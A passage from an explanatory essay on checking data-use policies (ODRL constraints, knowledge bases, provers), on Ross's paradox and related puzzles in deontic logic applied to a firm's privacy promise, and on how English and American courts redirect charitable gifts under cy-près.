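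### Turning constraints into sets

In the method of Mustafa and colleagues, a knowledge base contains a finite set of concepts, a preorder ≤ on them, and a list of disjoint pairs, meaning pairs of concepts that cannot overlap. Narrower concepts inherit disjointness, so if Europe and Asia are disjoint, France and Japan are too. The knowledge base also matches the values in policies to concepts.

Each constraint then denotes the set of concepts that satisfy it. If *g* is the concept for the value in the constraint, the main cases are:

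| Operator | Concepts that satisfy the constraint |
|---|---|
| equals | *g* only |
| does not equal | every concept except *g* |
| isA, isPartOf | every concept *x* with *x* ≤ *g* |
| hasPart | every concept *x* with *g* ≤ *x* |

"isA" and "isPartOf" denote the same set because the method uses one ordering symbol for both kinds and parts. If the knowledge base has no concept for the value, the set is indeterminate.

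To compare two constraints on the same operand, the program checks whether their sets overlap:

- **Conflict:** the sets have no concept in common.
- **Compatible:** they have at least one in common.
- **Unknown:** the program can't tell, because a set is indeterminate.

When the sets of concepts for constraints *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both determinate, *c*₂ subsumes *c*₁ if every concept in the set for *c*₁ is also in the set for *c*₂. If any concept is missing, the program rejects the subsumption. If either set is indeterminate, the answer is Unknown. For example, "part of Europe" subsumes "part of France", so a policy that requires both could drop "part of Europe". Anything that conflicts with "part of Europe" also conflicts with "part of France".

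Compatibility is weaker than subsumption. Suppose an archive asks to do any kind of research, and a library allows only non-commercial use. If the knowledge base lists non-commercial research under both, the verdict is Compatible, even though the request also covers commercial research. The overlap test for consent had the same weakness. In *Formal Semantics and Foundational Grounding for Comparable ODRL Policies in Dataspace*, Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues later adopted a stricter definition, under which a request is Compatible only if the offer permits every use the request covers. The two definitions agree when a request names a single concept.

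### A French archive asks for German manuscripts

In the main example from Mustafa and colleagues, the Bavarian State Library lets people in Europe use its digitised German-language manuscripts for non-commercial purposes. A national archive in France wants to use them for scientific research and gives the language as French in its request.

| Operand | Library's offer | Archive's request | Verdict |
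|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Part of Europe | France | Compatible |
| Language | German | French | Conflict |
| Purpose | Non-commercial | Scientific research | Unknown |

The request must satisfy all three constraints, so the conflict over language blocks it. The separate verdicts still show the parties what to renegotiate. Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026) write in *Sort-Stratified Semantics for Temporal Conflict Detection in ODRL Policies* that a Compatible verdict permits an agreement, a Conflict means that someone must revise their terms, and an Unknown calls for a counter-offer or more information.

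The language conflict may come from a misunderstanding. W3C defines the language operand as the language of the asset, so the archive has asked for manuscripts in French. If it only meant that its researchers write in French, it used the wrong operand, and a better knowledge base wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The verdict on purpose is Unknown because the Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which supplies the terms for purposes, places scientific research under research and development without classifying it as commercial or non-commercial. This seems right, since the archive could be doing research for a film studio. If the archive dropped its language condition, the overall verdict would be Unknown, and the library would need to ask who was paying for the research.

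However, the set definition gives a different verdict. DPV has a concept for scientific research, so the archive's set is determinate and contains only that concept. The library's set contains everything that DPV records as non-commercial, which doesn't include scientific research. The two sets don't overlap, so the verdict should be Conflict. Mustafa and colleagues point out that every verdict is definite when the knowledge base has a concept for every value.

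The Unknown comes from their software, which uses an automated prover to try to prove that some concept satisfies both constraints, then that none does. For scientific research, the prover can do neither. The software follows the open-world assumption of description logics, which leaves a missing link undecided, whereas the set definition treats it as false.

The difference affects the paper's central theorem, that a Conflict verdict means no value satisfies both constraints. The theorem is supposed to hold even if the knowledge base is incomplete. But if somebody forgot to record that a certain kind of research is non-commercial, the set definition would produce a false Conflict. The provers' test wouldn't, because it requires positive grounds for ruling out an overlap. The paper also proves that new knowledge never reverses a definite verdict, but only for cases where the order stays the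 same. Adding the forgotten link changes the order, and under the set definition it would turn the Conflict into Compatible.

Assuming a vocabulary is complete is different from assuming a policy is complete. Bonatti, Fornara and Harth note in *Some Open Issues Concerning the Semantics of ODRL 2.2* that ODRL has no way to state whether an action is allowed when a policy neither permits nor prohibits it. They provisionally treat such an action as forbidden. A library could sensibly adopt that rule, but to tell whether its policy permitted the archive's research, it would still need to know whether the research was non-commercial.

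### Two provers and 154 problems

Mustafa and colleagues tested their method on 154 problems using two provers, Vampire and Z3, which search for proofs in different ways. Both returned the same verdict on every problem. This is good evidence that the verdicts follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true, because both provers used the same ones. If the axioms had placed France in Asia, both provers would have returned the same wrong answer. The knowledge bases were also tiny, and the main ones had four places, ten purposes and ten languages.

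Two of the problems show that a result can depend on whether the knowledge base includes facts about what a concept is not. In both, a policy requires a purpose to be either commercial or non-commercial, but not both. A request for non-commercial research is Compatible because the knowledge base includes the fact that such research isn't commercial. To a person, a request for commercial research looks symmetrical, but it is Unknown because nobody had recorded that commercial research isn't non-commercial.

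The method also compares one operand at a time, on the assumption that operands are independent. The later paper on time limits has a counterexample. The Bavarian library's offer requires exactly thirty days of actual use, while the French National Library wants to finish within ten days of starting. The method finds no conflict because these constraints concern different operands, but nobody can use a manuscript for thirty days in a ten-day period. Purposes and recipients may also be connected. For example, a non-commercial purpose would be hard to reconcile with a recipient that only sells advertising.

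### Translating terms between vocabularies

So far both sides have used the same knowledge base. In practice, the library might name places using GeoNames, a geographical database, while the archive uses country codes. Mustafa and colleagues connect them with an alignment, a mapping from terms in one vocabulary to terms in the other. It may leave some terms out, but it must meet four conditions:

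1. Different terms have different counterparts.
2. One term falls under another exactly when its counterpart falls under the other's counterpart.
3. Disjoint terms have disjoint counterparts.
4. If a term used in a policy has a counterpart, so does every term below it.

A constraint whose term has no counterpart in the other vocabulary becomes indeterminate, so the verdict is normally Unknown. For example, GeoNames includes Bavaria but a list of countries doesn't, so a policy limited to Bavaria can't be compared with a request that uses the list. None of the 23 alignment tests produced a false Conflict.

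Condition 4 is meant to prevent conflicts that exist only in the translation. Suppose "non-commercial research" is the only concept below both "research" and "non-commercial use". If a mapping keeps the two broad terms but drops the narrow one, their translated sets no longer overlap, and the program reports a false conflict.

But taken literally, condition 4 prevents the library from translating "Europe" into any vocabulary without an entry for Bavaria, because Bavaria is below Germany, which is below Europe. As a result, even the library's offer of access throughout Europe becomes Unknown. The library could avoid this problem by translating the archive's "France" into GeoNames instead.

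The four conditions also concern only the structure of the vocabularies. If both vocabularies contain just Europe, France and Germany, an alignment that maps France to Germany and Germany to France meets every condition, but a request from Paris would appear to come from Germany. So a person who knows what the terms mean still has to check the mapping.

Real vocabularies may not match closely enough for the theorems to apply. In *Bridging DPV and ODRL for Legally-Oriented Usage Control in Data Spaces*, Esteves and Pandit link eleven of DPV's data operations, including "delete" and "transfer", to ODRL actions. They classify all eleven pairs as close matches, meaning the terms are very similar but not strictly equivalent. Close matches help someone writing a policy, but they don't guarantee that whatever falls under one term also falls under the other.

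### Incomplete but never wrong

A program can't detect every false link by logic alone, so it is hard to avoid assuming that all the recorded links are correct. That assumption is fairly safe for countries and continents. But a vocabulary can be correct by its own definitions and still misrepresent what people agreed.

In the ODRL vocabulary, W3C defines "sell" as transferring ownership of an asset to a third party for compensation "while deleting the original asset". The firm that sold encrypted customer data to a broker presumably kept its own copy, so if its promise had been encoded as a ban on "sell", a program could correctly conclude that the firm had not broken the ban. A ban on "distribute", which means supplying the asset to third parties, would have covered the deal. Whether the program finds a breach therefore depends on a choice between two definitions that the customers never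 saw.

Gaps in the knowledge base can also be dangerous. The method rejects any access request whose purpose is missing from the knowledge base, which is suitably cautious. But if the licence's own term is missing, any purpose in the knowledge base satisfies the constraint. Suppose a library permits its manuscripts to be used only for palaeography, the study of old handwriting, and the knowledge base includes marketing but not palaeography. A request to use the manuscripts for marketing would then satisfy the purpose constraint.

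### Fair use of labour as a kind of sustainability

Value terms put more strain on the assumption, because people can disagree about a link without either side having made a mistake. Imagine a charity that collects data about clothing factories and licenses it for any purpose that is a kind of sustainability. A clothing company requests the data for "fair use of labour", which it explains as checking that its suppliers pay for overtime. The verdict depends on how the knowledge base relates the two terms:

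| Knowledge base | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Fair use of labour is a kind of sustainability | Compatible |
| Fair use of labour and sustainability are disjoint | Conflict |
| No link or disjointness recorded | Unknown, by the provers' test |

Someone who thinks sustainability includes social conditions would choose the first knowledge base, while someone who reserves the word for the environment might choose the second. Vampire and Z3 would presumably reach the same verdicts in all three cases, and every verdict would be sound relative to its knowledge base. But the first two knowledge bases can't both be free of errors, as the theorem assumes, and the theorem doesn't show which to choose. A map can settle whether France is in Europe, but to settle whether this licence covers labour, somebody has to find out what the charity meant by "sustainability".

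A contested link also affects every term below it. If an engineer places "monitoring working hours" under fair use of labour, it also becomes a kind of sustainability in the first knowledge base. Neither link looks absurd on its own, but together they could let the company use the data to find out which workers leave early, under a licence that the charity may have written to reduce water pollution.

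If the charity uses the first knowledge base and the company uses the second, the alignment conditions rule out matching both terms by name, because one term falls under the other in the charity's vocabulary but not in the company's. If that leaves "sustainability" without a counterpart, the verdict is Unknown. This protection works only if somebody checks the conditions, and an engineer in a hurry may just match identical words.

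Engineers who share a knowledge base could get the same protection by leaving contested links out and using the provers' test. The program would then return Unknown more often, and the company would have to ask the charity whether checking overtime counts. That would slow the negotiation, but the question would go to the people who wrote the licence.

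## The promise to post a letter

Even when everyone agrees which terms fall under which, a program can reach wrong conclusions about what someone is obliged to do. The standard example is a puzzle the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941. In Standard Deontic Logic, if you ought to post a letter, you also ought to post it or burn it. The rule that produces this odd duty also turns a promise not to sell data into a duty to protect privacy.

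### Deriving Ross's paradox

Let *p* stand for "you post the letter", *b* for "you burn the letter" and O for "it ought to be that". The derivation uses the rule that passes obligations upwards, which logicians call the inheritance rule because whatever an obligatory act logically entails inherits its status:

1. *p* → (*p* ∨ *b*). If you post the letter, you post it or burn it. This is a logical truth.
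2. O*p*. You ought to post the letter.
3. O(*p* ∨ *b*). By the inheritance rule, you ought to post it or burn it.

The trouble starts when somebody acts on the conclusion:

| What you do with the letter | "Post it" | "Post it or burn it" |
|---|---|---|
| Post it | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| Burn it | Broken | Fulfilled |
| Leave it in the hall | Broken | Broken |

Ross meant the example as an argument against a logic of commands. Commands are neither true nor false, so it is unclear how one could follow from another. Some philosophers had suggested describing what happens when someone obeys a command, drawing a conclusion from that description, and turning the conclusion back into a command. Ross showed that this method leads from "Post the letter!" to "Post the letter or burn it!" Hansen points out in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* that once there is a single command, even the worst behaviour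 obeys infinitely many commands derived from it.

If refusing to sell data entails protecting privacy, the same rule gives the firm a general duty to protect privacy. That entailment isn't a logical truth, but some versions of the logic don't need it to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such version, due to Kanger and Anderson, in which something is obligatory if it must be the case when people meet all the relevant demands. Inheritance then applies wherever one thing necessarily involves another, so an engineer who treats the links in a taxonomy as necessary gets the duty to protect privacy automatically.

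Selling encrypted data fulfils the firm's general duty, at least as the firm sees it, just as burning the letter fulfils the duty to post it or burn it. The firm's duty sounds more respectable because people care about privacy, whereas nobody wants letters in general to be posted or burned.

### Murdering gently

In 1984 James Forrester published a puzzle in which the inheritance rule produces an outright contradiction:

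1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith murders Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Murdering someone gently entails murdering them, so Smith ought to murder Jones.

Standard Deontic Logic doesn't allow conflicting obligations, so lines 1 and 5 can't both be true.

Rules about data often resemble line 2. Suppose that any firm selling customer data ought to sell it in encrypted form. Our firm sells some, so it ought to make an encrypted sale. Therefore it ought to make a sale, which it promised not to do. Even without that last step, the firm could claim it was obliged to make the encrypted sale.

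One reply is that line 2 concerns only the manner of the murder, and that perhaps the whole conditional, "if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently", ought to be true. But in standard logic this conditional is true whenever Smith murders nobody, so the ban on murder already entails that it ought to be true. The ban entails the same for "if Smith murders Jones, he does it brutally". Hansen discusses Arthur Prior's version of this problem, in which a ban on stealing implies that anyone who steals ought to commit adultery.

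The philosopher G. H. von Wright responded to Prior by introducing a separate operator for conditional obligations. With this operator, a program can derive that encryption is obligatory given a sale, without deriving that the firm ought to make an encrypted sale. But the program also needs a rule for when a conditional obligation becomes unconditional. The obvious rule, that it does so once the condition is true, brings back line 4 and the contradiction.

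### Permission to burn the letter

"Post it or burn it" also sounds wrong because it seems to offer a choice. In Standard Deontic Logic, whatever is obligatory is permissible, so if you ought to post the letter or burn it, you may post it or burn it. By the free-choice rule, permission to do one thing or another is permission to do each, so you may burn it.

The free-choice rule is hard to give up, because people rely on it whenever someone offers them a choice. But as the discussion of strong and weak permission showed, it makes everything permissible if permissions also pass upwards.

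An obvious repair is to offer people only the choices that somebody actually gave them, leaving out any that were derived by logic. This is enough for the letter, where the option of burning it comes only from the derivation, but it isn't enough in general. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) finds that an unrestricted free-choice rule yields too many permissions even if we ignore disjunctions that come from weakening an obligation. In its example, the rule permits someone not to pay a bill that they are obliged to pay. The paper therefore uses a guarded version of the rule.

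### Whether to keep the inheritance rule

Many logicians accept Ross's conclusion and deny that it is a problem. Hansen reports that von Wright first called it "odd" but later "not in the least paradoxical". On this view, "you ought to post it or burn it" means only that you can't meet all your obligations unless you do one or the other. That is true because you can't meet them all without posting the letter, but it doesn't follow that doing either one is enough. The sentence is misleading because a speaker who knew that you ought to post the letter would normally just say so.

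This reply makes derived obligations nearly useless as guides to action or as evidence of good conduct. A compliance department could inflate its count of fulfilled obligations without limit by including derived ones.

Other logicians reject the rule. *A semantics for obligations* (2008) uses a variant of Ross's example in which you ought to post a letter and ought to water the plants. By the inheritance rule, you ought to post the letter or not water the plants, which the paper calls "obvious nonsense". Its semantics still allows disjunctive obligations, such as a duty to call an ambulance or give first aid after an accident. But if you add situations to a set that represents an obligation, the larger set may not represent one, so the step from "post the letter" to "post the letter or burn it" fails.

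*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which encodes obligations as a logic program, also rejects the step, on the grounds that nothing supports burning a letter as a way of mailing it. This doesn't answer Ross, though it is good advice for anyone writing a knowledge base. In the paper's encoding, one rule derives posting from mailing and another derives burning from mailing, so anyone who mailed the letter would do both, whereas Ross's disjunction requires only one.

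Sven Danielsson tried to keep the useful part of the rule. If the door ought to be closed and the light turned on, we can infer that the door ought to be closed, because either can happen without the other. Posting the letter, by contrast, can't happen without posting it or burning it, so Danielsson's restriction seems to block Ross's inference. Hansen shows how to get round this by adding an unrelated duty to write the letter:

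1. You ought to post the letter and write it.
2. Posting the letter is logically equivalent to "post it or burn it, and post it or don't burn it".
3. Regroup the duties so that "post it or burn it" is one part, and everything else, including writing the letter, is the other.
4. The restriction allows us to separate these parts, since someone could write the letter and then neither post nor burn it. So you ought to post it or burn it.

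Rejecting the rule also has an unwelcome effect on prohibitions, which depend on it to cover specific acts. "Not selling encrypted data" means "not selling the data or not encrypting it", so inferring a ban on selling encrypted data from a ban on selling data has the same form as Ross's inference. A logic that blocks one will block the other unless it treats prohibitions separately. Hansen remarks that under Danielsson's proposal, people who know that stealing is forbidden may still wonder whether readers of Proust are allowed to steal.

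Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics, a more recent approach, analyses a command by the exact ways of complying with it, which include nothing irrelevant. Roughly, command B follows from command A if every way of complying with A includes a way of complying with B, and every way of complying with B is part of a way of complying with A. Burning a letter isn't part of any way of posting it, so "post it or burn it" doesn't follow from "post it". "Post the letter" still follows from "post the letter and water the plants".

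In *Compliance and Conjunction*, Elgin acknowledges that Fine's account resolves Ross's puzzle elegantly, but offers counterexamples to its treatment of conjunctive commands. The account also creates a problem for anyone who reasons from specific duties to general ones. Encrypting data with a short key isn't part of encrypting it with a long key, so a duty to use a long key would no longer imply a duty to encrypt, and the obligation row of the direction table would lose its least controversial example.

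Keeping the inheritance rule seems the simplest option for a program that checks promises, provided that the program records which obligations people undertook and which it derived. It can then use derived obligations to find breaches, because anyone who fails to do what a promised act entails hasn't done the act. But it should never treat fulfilling a derived obligation as proof that someone kept the original promise.

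Language models don't necessarily follow any of these logics consistently. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested models on inferences including Ross's, in the form "You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie", and the free-choice rule. Even the best models were often inconsistent about simpler steps, such as inferring that whatever is obligatory is permitted. The wording may explain some of this. One example goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health", which a model could reasonably reject because "can choose" suggests that neglecting your health is also fine.

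### Three ways to misreport a promise

At least one inference from a promise to a value is sound. If the firm refused to sell the data, and refusing to sell it protects privacy, then the firm protected privacy in at least one way. It may still have failed to protect privacy in other ways, such as by leaving a laptop containing customer records on a train.

Reports about promises can go wrong in at least three ways. The classification below is this report's own.

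| Error | The firm's argument | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the value as the promise | "We protected our customers' privacy, so we kept our promise." | Everything that protects privacy is a refusal to sell. |
| Swapping siblings | "We encrypted the data instead, which does the same job." | Encrypting data is a way of refusing to sell it. |
| Redefining a term | "A sale means giving up our own copy, so we never sold anything." | The firm and its customers understood "sell" this way when the firm made the promise. |

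Treating the general value as if it were the specific promise reverses a subsumption. Someone makes the same mistake if they burn a letter they ought to have posted, then say they did what they ought to because they posted it or burned it. A program that stores only the general duty is bound to make this error, because it has nothing more specific to compare with the firm's conduct.

The firm may swap one sibling for another even when everyone remembers the promise. It may admit that it sold the data and argue that encrypting it was just as good. A program can't assess this argument using only the fact that encrypting data and not selling it both fall under protecting privacy, because sharing a parent doesn't make one act an acceptable replacement for another.

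Redefining a term is the hardest of the three to detect, because every later inference may be valid. The ODRL definition of "sell", which requires the seller to delete the original, would clear the firm this way. Storing the definitions with the promise would help. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, holds that promises bind by communicating an intention to undertake an obligation. On that account, a definition the firm adopted later or never disclosed can't narrow what it promised.

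Someone can interpret a promise later without redefining it. If the firm gives a broker data in exchange for free advertising, the promise may not settle whether this is a sale. Whoever decides can do so faithfully by asking what the customers would reasonably have understood the promise to mean.

### When a substitute keeps the promise

Sometimes a person can keep a promise by doing something other than what they said they would do. In an example from Riedener and Schwind's *The Point of Promises*, Eve promises to wear her red jacket to a rally so that Joel can find her in the crowd. If she wears an equally conspicuous yellow coat instead and tells him in time, she has done what she owed him. The red jacket and the yellow coat are siblings in the hierarchy, so this looks like a counterexample to the idea that swapping siblings is an error.

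Riedener and Schwind explain the case by the "point" of a promise, which is the reason the promisor communicates for doing the act for the promisee's sake. A substitute fulfils the promise if the point clearly favours it at least as much as the original act. Suppose Alice promises to meet Brandon at the pub because he has had a bad week. She can't fulfil the promise by sending him Led Zeppelin records instead, even if they would cheer him up as much. Company and music are such different benefits that, as with the careers in law and music, he could reasonably prefer either. The point therefore doesn't clearly favour the records at least as much as meeting him.

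The firm fails this test. If its promise was meant to protect customers' privacy, a customer could reasonably prefer that no broker held her records in any form, since keys leak and people break codes. Unlike Eve, the firm also made the change without telling its customers beforehand.

The firm might argue instead that encryption removed the point of the promise. Riedener and Schwind accept that this can happen. If a violinist promises not to play on Sundays for the sake of a neighbour who then goes deaf, the obligation ends. But they hold that whether the point has gone depends on what the promisee can reasonably believe. In another of their examples, Rose promises to help with the baptism of Sam's daughter and then loses her faith. She still owes him her help if he can reasonably believe that baptism is good for the child. Likewise, even if the firm's engineers are certain that nobody can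 break their encryption, the firm is still bound by its promise if its customers have reasonable doubts.

The point of a promise can also make it stricter than its words. If Alice promises to be outside the pub at eight and leaves at 8.01, she has done what she said but still wronged Brandon. A firm that "rented" its customers' data to brokers would be in a similar position. A program that checked only whether conduct fell under the words of a promise would clear both Alice and the firm. Comparing conduct with the specific promise therefore avoids the three errors but doesn't guarantee the right verdict.

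Someone who breaks a promise may still have to serve its purpose. A father who promised his children he would give up smoking for the sake of his lungs, and then smoked at a party, still shouldn't smoke the next day. Similarly, the firm should at least stop selling data, and probably try to get the broker to delete what it bought. Doing so would make the breach less serious, but the firm would still have broken its promise.

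### Latitude and release

Some promises are general from the start. "I'll help you move house" normally lets the speaker choose between carrying boxes and lending a van. Imperfect duties, such as the duty to help people in need, leave similar latitude about whom to help, when and how much. Here the disjunction is part of the original commitment, as with calling an ambulance or giving first aid, so doing either fulfils it. If the firm had promised only to "protect privacy", and its customers understood that it would choose the means, then "we protected privacy by encrypting your data" could be a faithful report. That promise would have been weaker, and customers who objected to sales would have needed to ask for a more specific one.

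A general reading can also be faithful if the promisee accepts a substitute. Theories of promising disagree about why promises bind, but several give the promisee control over release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) surveys them:

- H. L. A. Hart holds that a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over what the promisor does in some specific matter.
- David Owens thinks that people often want this authority for its own sake, and not only so that they can predict or coordinate what others do.
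- T. M. Scanlon bases promises on the expectations they create. In his principle, the promisor must do the act, without special justification for not doing it, unless the promisee consents to its not being done.

Owens's view gives a reason to be stricter than Riedener and Schwind. If Joel has an interest in deciding what Eve wears, and not just in finding her, then she should ask him about the yellow coat instead of just telling him. The difference between asking and telling hardly matters for a coat, but it matters more for customer data, because many people want a say in who holds their records even if nobody will misuse them.

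The theories also differ on whether the firm can excuse itself by showing that the sale harmed nobody. Scanlon doesn't require the promisee to suffer any loss beyond the disappointed expectation. Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory, which treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, does require a loss. Even on her theory, customers who paid more for the firm's products because of its promise may have lost something, however good the encryption was.

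A revised privacy policy wouldn't normally release the firm either. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can force on another person. If that is right, the firm can offer its customers a promise to encrypt in place of its promise not to sell, but it can't make the exchange without their agreement. One customer's agreement doesn't release the firm from its promises to the others, and a program shouldn't record silence as agreement. A customer who learns of the sale afterwards may forgive the firm, but the firm will still have broken its promise.

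A promisee who has died cannot release the promisor, which is one reason courts sometimes have to decide whether a charity may use an old gift for a new purpose.

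## Charitable gifts whose stated purpose fails

When a seminary closes or a law makes a cause obsolete, a donor who left money to it in a will has died and cannot approve another use. Courts in England and the United States then decide whether the money may go to a similar cause or must go to the donor's heirs. They apply the doctrine of cy-près, Norman French for "as near as possible". It is a legal test for when a general value may replace a specific commitment, and the donor's intention matters more than how similar the two causes are.

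### When a court may redirect a gift

English law distinguishes gifts by when their purpose failed. The judge Zacaroli (2020), in *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd & Ors*, sets out the rules:

- **Initial failure:** the purpose was already impossible when the gift took effect, which for a will is normally the donor's death. The court can redirect the money only if the donor had a "general charitable intention".
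- **Subsequent failure:** the purpose became impossible later. By then the money belongs to charity and the heirs have no claim, so the court needs to find only that the donor gave it outright.

A donor's heirs may get the money she left to a seminary if it closes the week before she dies, but they normally can't if it closes the week after.

A donor can have a general charitable intention without wishing to support every kind of charity. One judge suggested asking whether the changes needed to make the donor's scheme workable would frustrate the donor's intention.

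The *Charities Act 2011* governs when a court or the Charity Commission, the regulator, may change a gift's purposes. The occasions include these:

- Nobody can carry out the purposes, or not in line with the donor's directions and "the spirit of the gift".
- Other people or bodies already provide adequately for them.
- They are no longer a suitable and effective use of the money, given the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions.

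In choosing new purposes, the court or the Commission must consider the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to the original purposes, and the need for purposes that are suitable and effective today. The Act still requires a general charitable intention when a gift fails from the outset, with some exceptions.

American courts have often used the formula in the *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959), quoted in Dale's *The Buck Trust* (1987). If a particular charitable purpose is or becomes impossible, impracticable or illegal, and the donor "manifested a more general intention to devote the property to charitable purposes", the court directs the property to another purpose within that general intention.

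Three decisions show how differently such requests can end:

| Gift | Specific term | General purpose claimed | Proposed sibling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Re Rymer*, England, 1895 | A named seminary | Training priests | The seminary that took in its students | The gift failed |
| *Jackson v. Phillips*, Massachusetts, 1867 | Turning public opinion against slavery | Helping black Americans | Schools for freed slaves | The court redirected the gift |
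| Buck Trust, California, 1986 | Charity in Marin County | Charity in the San Francisco Bay Area | Charity in four other counties | The court refused |

### A seminary and a sheep farm

The donor in *Re Rymer* left money to a seminary that trained priests for the diocese of Westminster. It closed before he died, and its students moved to a seminary near Birmingham. The money could have gone to the second seminary, but the Court of Appeal held that the gift had failed. Lord Justice Lindley asked whether the donor's chosen method was "only machinery" or the substance of the gift. The main evidence was the wording of the will, which tied the money to the purposes of the original seminary. *The Construction of Charitable Gifts* (1975) describes the gift as confined to a particular institution at a particular place, and adds that courts do not readily interpret gifts this way.

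The High Court of Australia (1940) reached the opposite result about Milly Milly, a sheep and wheat farm that a donor had left for training orphan boys in farming. The homestead was too small, the equipment too old and the income too low. Four judges, with two dissenting, held that the donor mainly wanted to train Australian orphans to farm, and that using this farm was not essential.

To a program, the two gifts look alike:

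- TrainsPriests ⊓ AtTheSeminary ⊑ TrainsPriests
- TrainsFarmers ⊓ AtMillyMilly ⊑ TrainsFarmers

Both subsumptions are logical truths. In each case, dropping the place leaves a more general purpose that a sibling could serve. The courts disagreed about whether the donor would have dropped the place, and neither formula contains that information.

### An anti-slavery fund after abolition

Francis Jackson of Boston, who died in 1861, left a board of trustees $10,000 to create "a public sentiment that will put an end to negro slavery" in the United States. His heirs challenged the gift, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery while the court was considering the case. In *Edmund Jackson vs. Wendell Phillips & others* (1867), the heirs argued that the fund had achieved its whole object, which was "not to educate, feed, clothe or transport slaves; but to free them".

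The court replied that Jackson's immediate purpose was the moral education of the public and his ultimate purpose was to improve the condition of black Americans. Abolition had completed neither. The judges relied on several features of the will:

- Jackson wanted the trustees to become a permanent organisation and hoped that "the friends of the slave" would give them more money.
- He left another $2,000 to help fugitive slaves, which suggested that he cared about the people as well as the institution of slavery.
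- He wanted a separate board for women's rights to last until women had equal rights, but set no such end point for the anti-slavery board.

This evidence makes it plausible that Jackson would have wanted the work to continue, but it doesn't show which work. Four of the seven active trustees wanted to divide the money between the weekly newspaper *Anti-Slavery Standard* and a society that ran schools for freed slaves in the South. The other three wanted all of it to go to the schools. The court agreed with one of its officers, who had recommended the schools on the grounds that educating freed slaves was the aim nearest to freeing them and that the newspaper, with at most 3,000 copies, would do little for them.

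The newspaper would have kept Jackson's method, since he had listed newspapers among the means of changing opinion, while the schools kept the people he wanted to help. Each proposal drops a different part of the original purpose, and neither of the resulting general purposes subsumes the other. Even an agreed taxonomy therefore doesn't determine which proposal is "as near as possible" to the original, and the court had to decide which part had mattered more to Jackson.

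### Money for a rich county

Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left most of her estate for the needy and for other charitable purposes in Marin County, California. The tax authorities valued her oil shares at about $11.7 million, but Shell bought them in 1979 for over $250 million. Marin was the second-wealthiest county in the United States. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, came to think that some of it would do more good elsewhere in the Bay Area.

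The Foundation's rules let it change a gift's purposes if its distribution committee was unanimous. In January 1984 four members voted for a change, two voted against and one abstained, so the Foundation asked a court for the change instead. It argued that spending everything in Marin had become "impracticable" because the fund had grown so much and the other counties needed the money more, though it did not claim that Marin had run out of charitable needs.

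As Dale points out, nobody had to search for a general charitable intention. Buck's will provided that if her purposes ever became impossible, the money should go to other public charities, although a lawyer had added this clause to secure a tax deduction. The parties disputed whether the specific purpose had failed. The judge excluded evidence of needs in the other counties, presumably because it seemed irrelevant to whether charity in Marin was practicable.

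The Foundation gave up its request in July 1986 after nearly six months of trial, but other groups pursued it, and the court rejected it that August. The judge also found that Buck had wanted the money spent in Marin however much it was worth. All five of her wills contained the restriction, and her lawyer and friend John Cook maintained that she would have kept it for a fund of any size.

John Simon, a Yale professor, argued that foundations usually match the area they serve to the money they have. He doubted that Buck would have wanted to be an exception, and thought she might have shared her unexpected wealth with Marin's neighbours. This is a reasonable guess about a typical philanthropist, but Buck's five wills are stronger evidence of what she wanted. The Foundation had also accepted the trust knowing how much the shares were worth.

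An English court could have considered a similar request more easily, because the present Act allows a change when a purpose is still practicable but no longer a suitable and effective use of the money. But the court would also have to consider the spirit of the gift, and the finding that Buck wanted the money spent in Marin however much it was worth would count heavily against a change.

### Whether courts invent the general intention

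Few donors explain what they would want if their plans failed. The judge in *Re Woodhams* (1981) said that looking for a general intention in the words of a gift often means following "a will-o'-the-wisp". Critics can fairly suspect that courts sometimes invent this intention.

Zacaroli's case involved roughly £500,000 that the banker Gaspard Farrer gave in 1928, to accumulate until it could pay off Britain's national debt. By July 2020 the fund held £512 million, or about 0.026% of the debt. Counsel for some of the donors' relatives argued that without clear words in the deed, a court could only speculate about a general intention. Zacaroli disagreed, holding that courts weigh the deed and its context on the balance of probabilities. He found that Farrer had a general intention to benefit the nation, partly because Farrer had called the fund's managers "Trustees for the Nation" and hoped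 that others would add to the fund.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Anyone who wants to pay off the national debt presumably wants to benefit the nation, but it doesn't follow that they would accept some other benefit instead. If the general intention could be inferred from the specific one, almost every gift would pass the test. The finding wasn't needed in this case, because paying off the debt was a realistic prospect in 1928 and became impossible only later. It also didn't determine where the money should go. According to XXIV's *Private Client Update Issue 24* (2022), the parties returned to court to argue over competing schemes.

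Courts can also interpret a donor's words broadly. Candia Midworth, a llama breeder, left her estate to whichever of six animal organisations "exist at the date of my death". By then three had transferred their work to new companies and a fourth, a wildlife sanctuary, had closed. McQuail (2025), in *British Camelids Limited v Brooke Hospital for Animals & Ors*, read "exist" as referring to the purposes of these four charities, not to the charities themselves. She reasoned that English law normally treats a gift to an unincorporated charity as a gift for its purposes.

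This seems sensible for the three reorganised charities, since Midworth probably didn't care about their legal form. It is less convincing for the sanctuary, because if its purposes exist for as long as animals need rescuing, requiring the sanctuary to still exist rules out almost nothing.

Defenders of cy-près reply that letting gifts fail serves donors worse. The Massachusetts court pointed out that many charities would fail because of events no donor could foresee, and the money would then go to heirs the donor deliberately passed over. This is a good argument for redirecting Jackson's gift, since he had devoted money to a cause his heirs were now trying to end. It is weaker for Midworth's, because if the four gifts had failed, the other two organisations she had chosen would have shared the whole estate. It does not support the request to move Buck's money, because her gift was still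 working.

Redirecting gifts may also put people off giving. Many people made this argument during the Buck case, according to Dale, who knew of no data on whether it happens.

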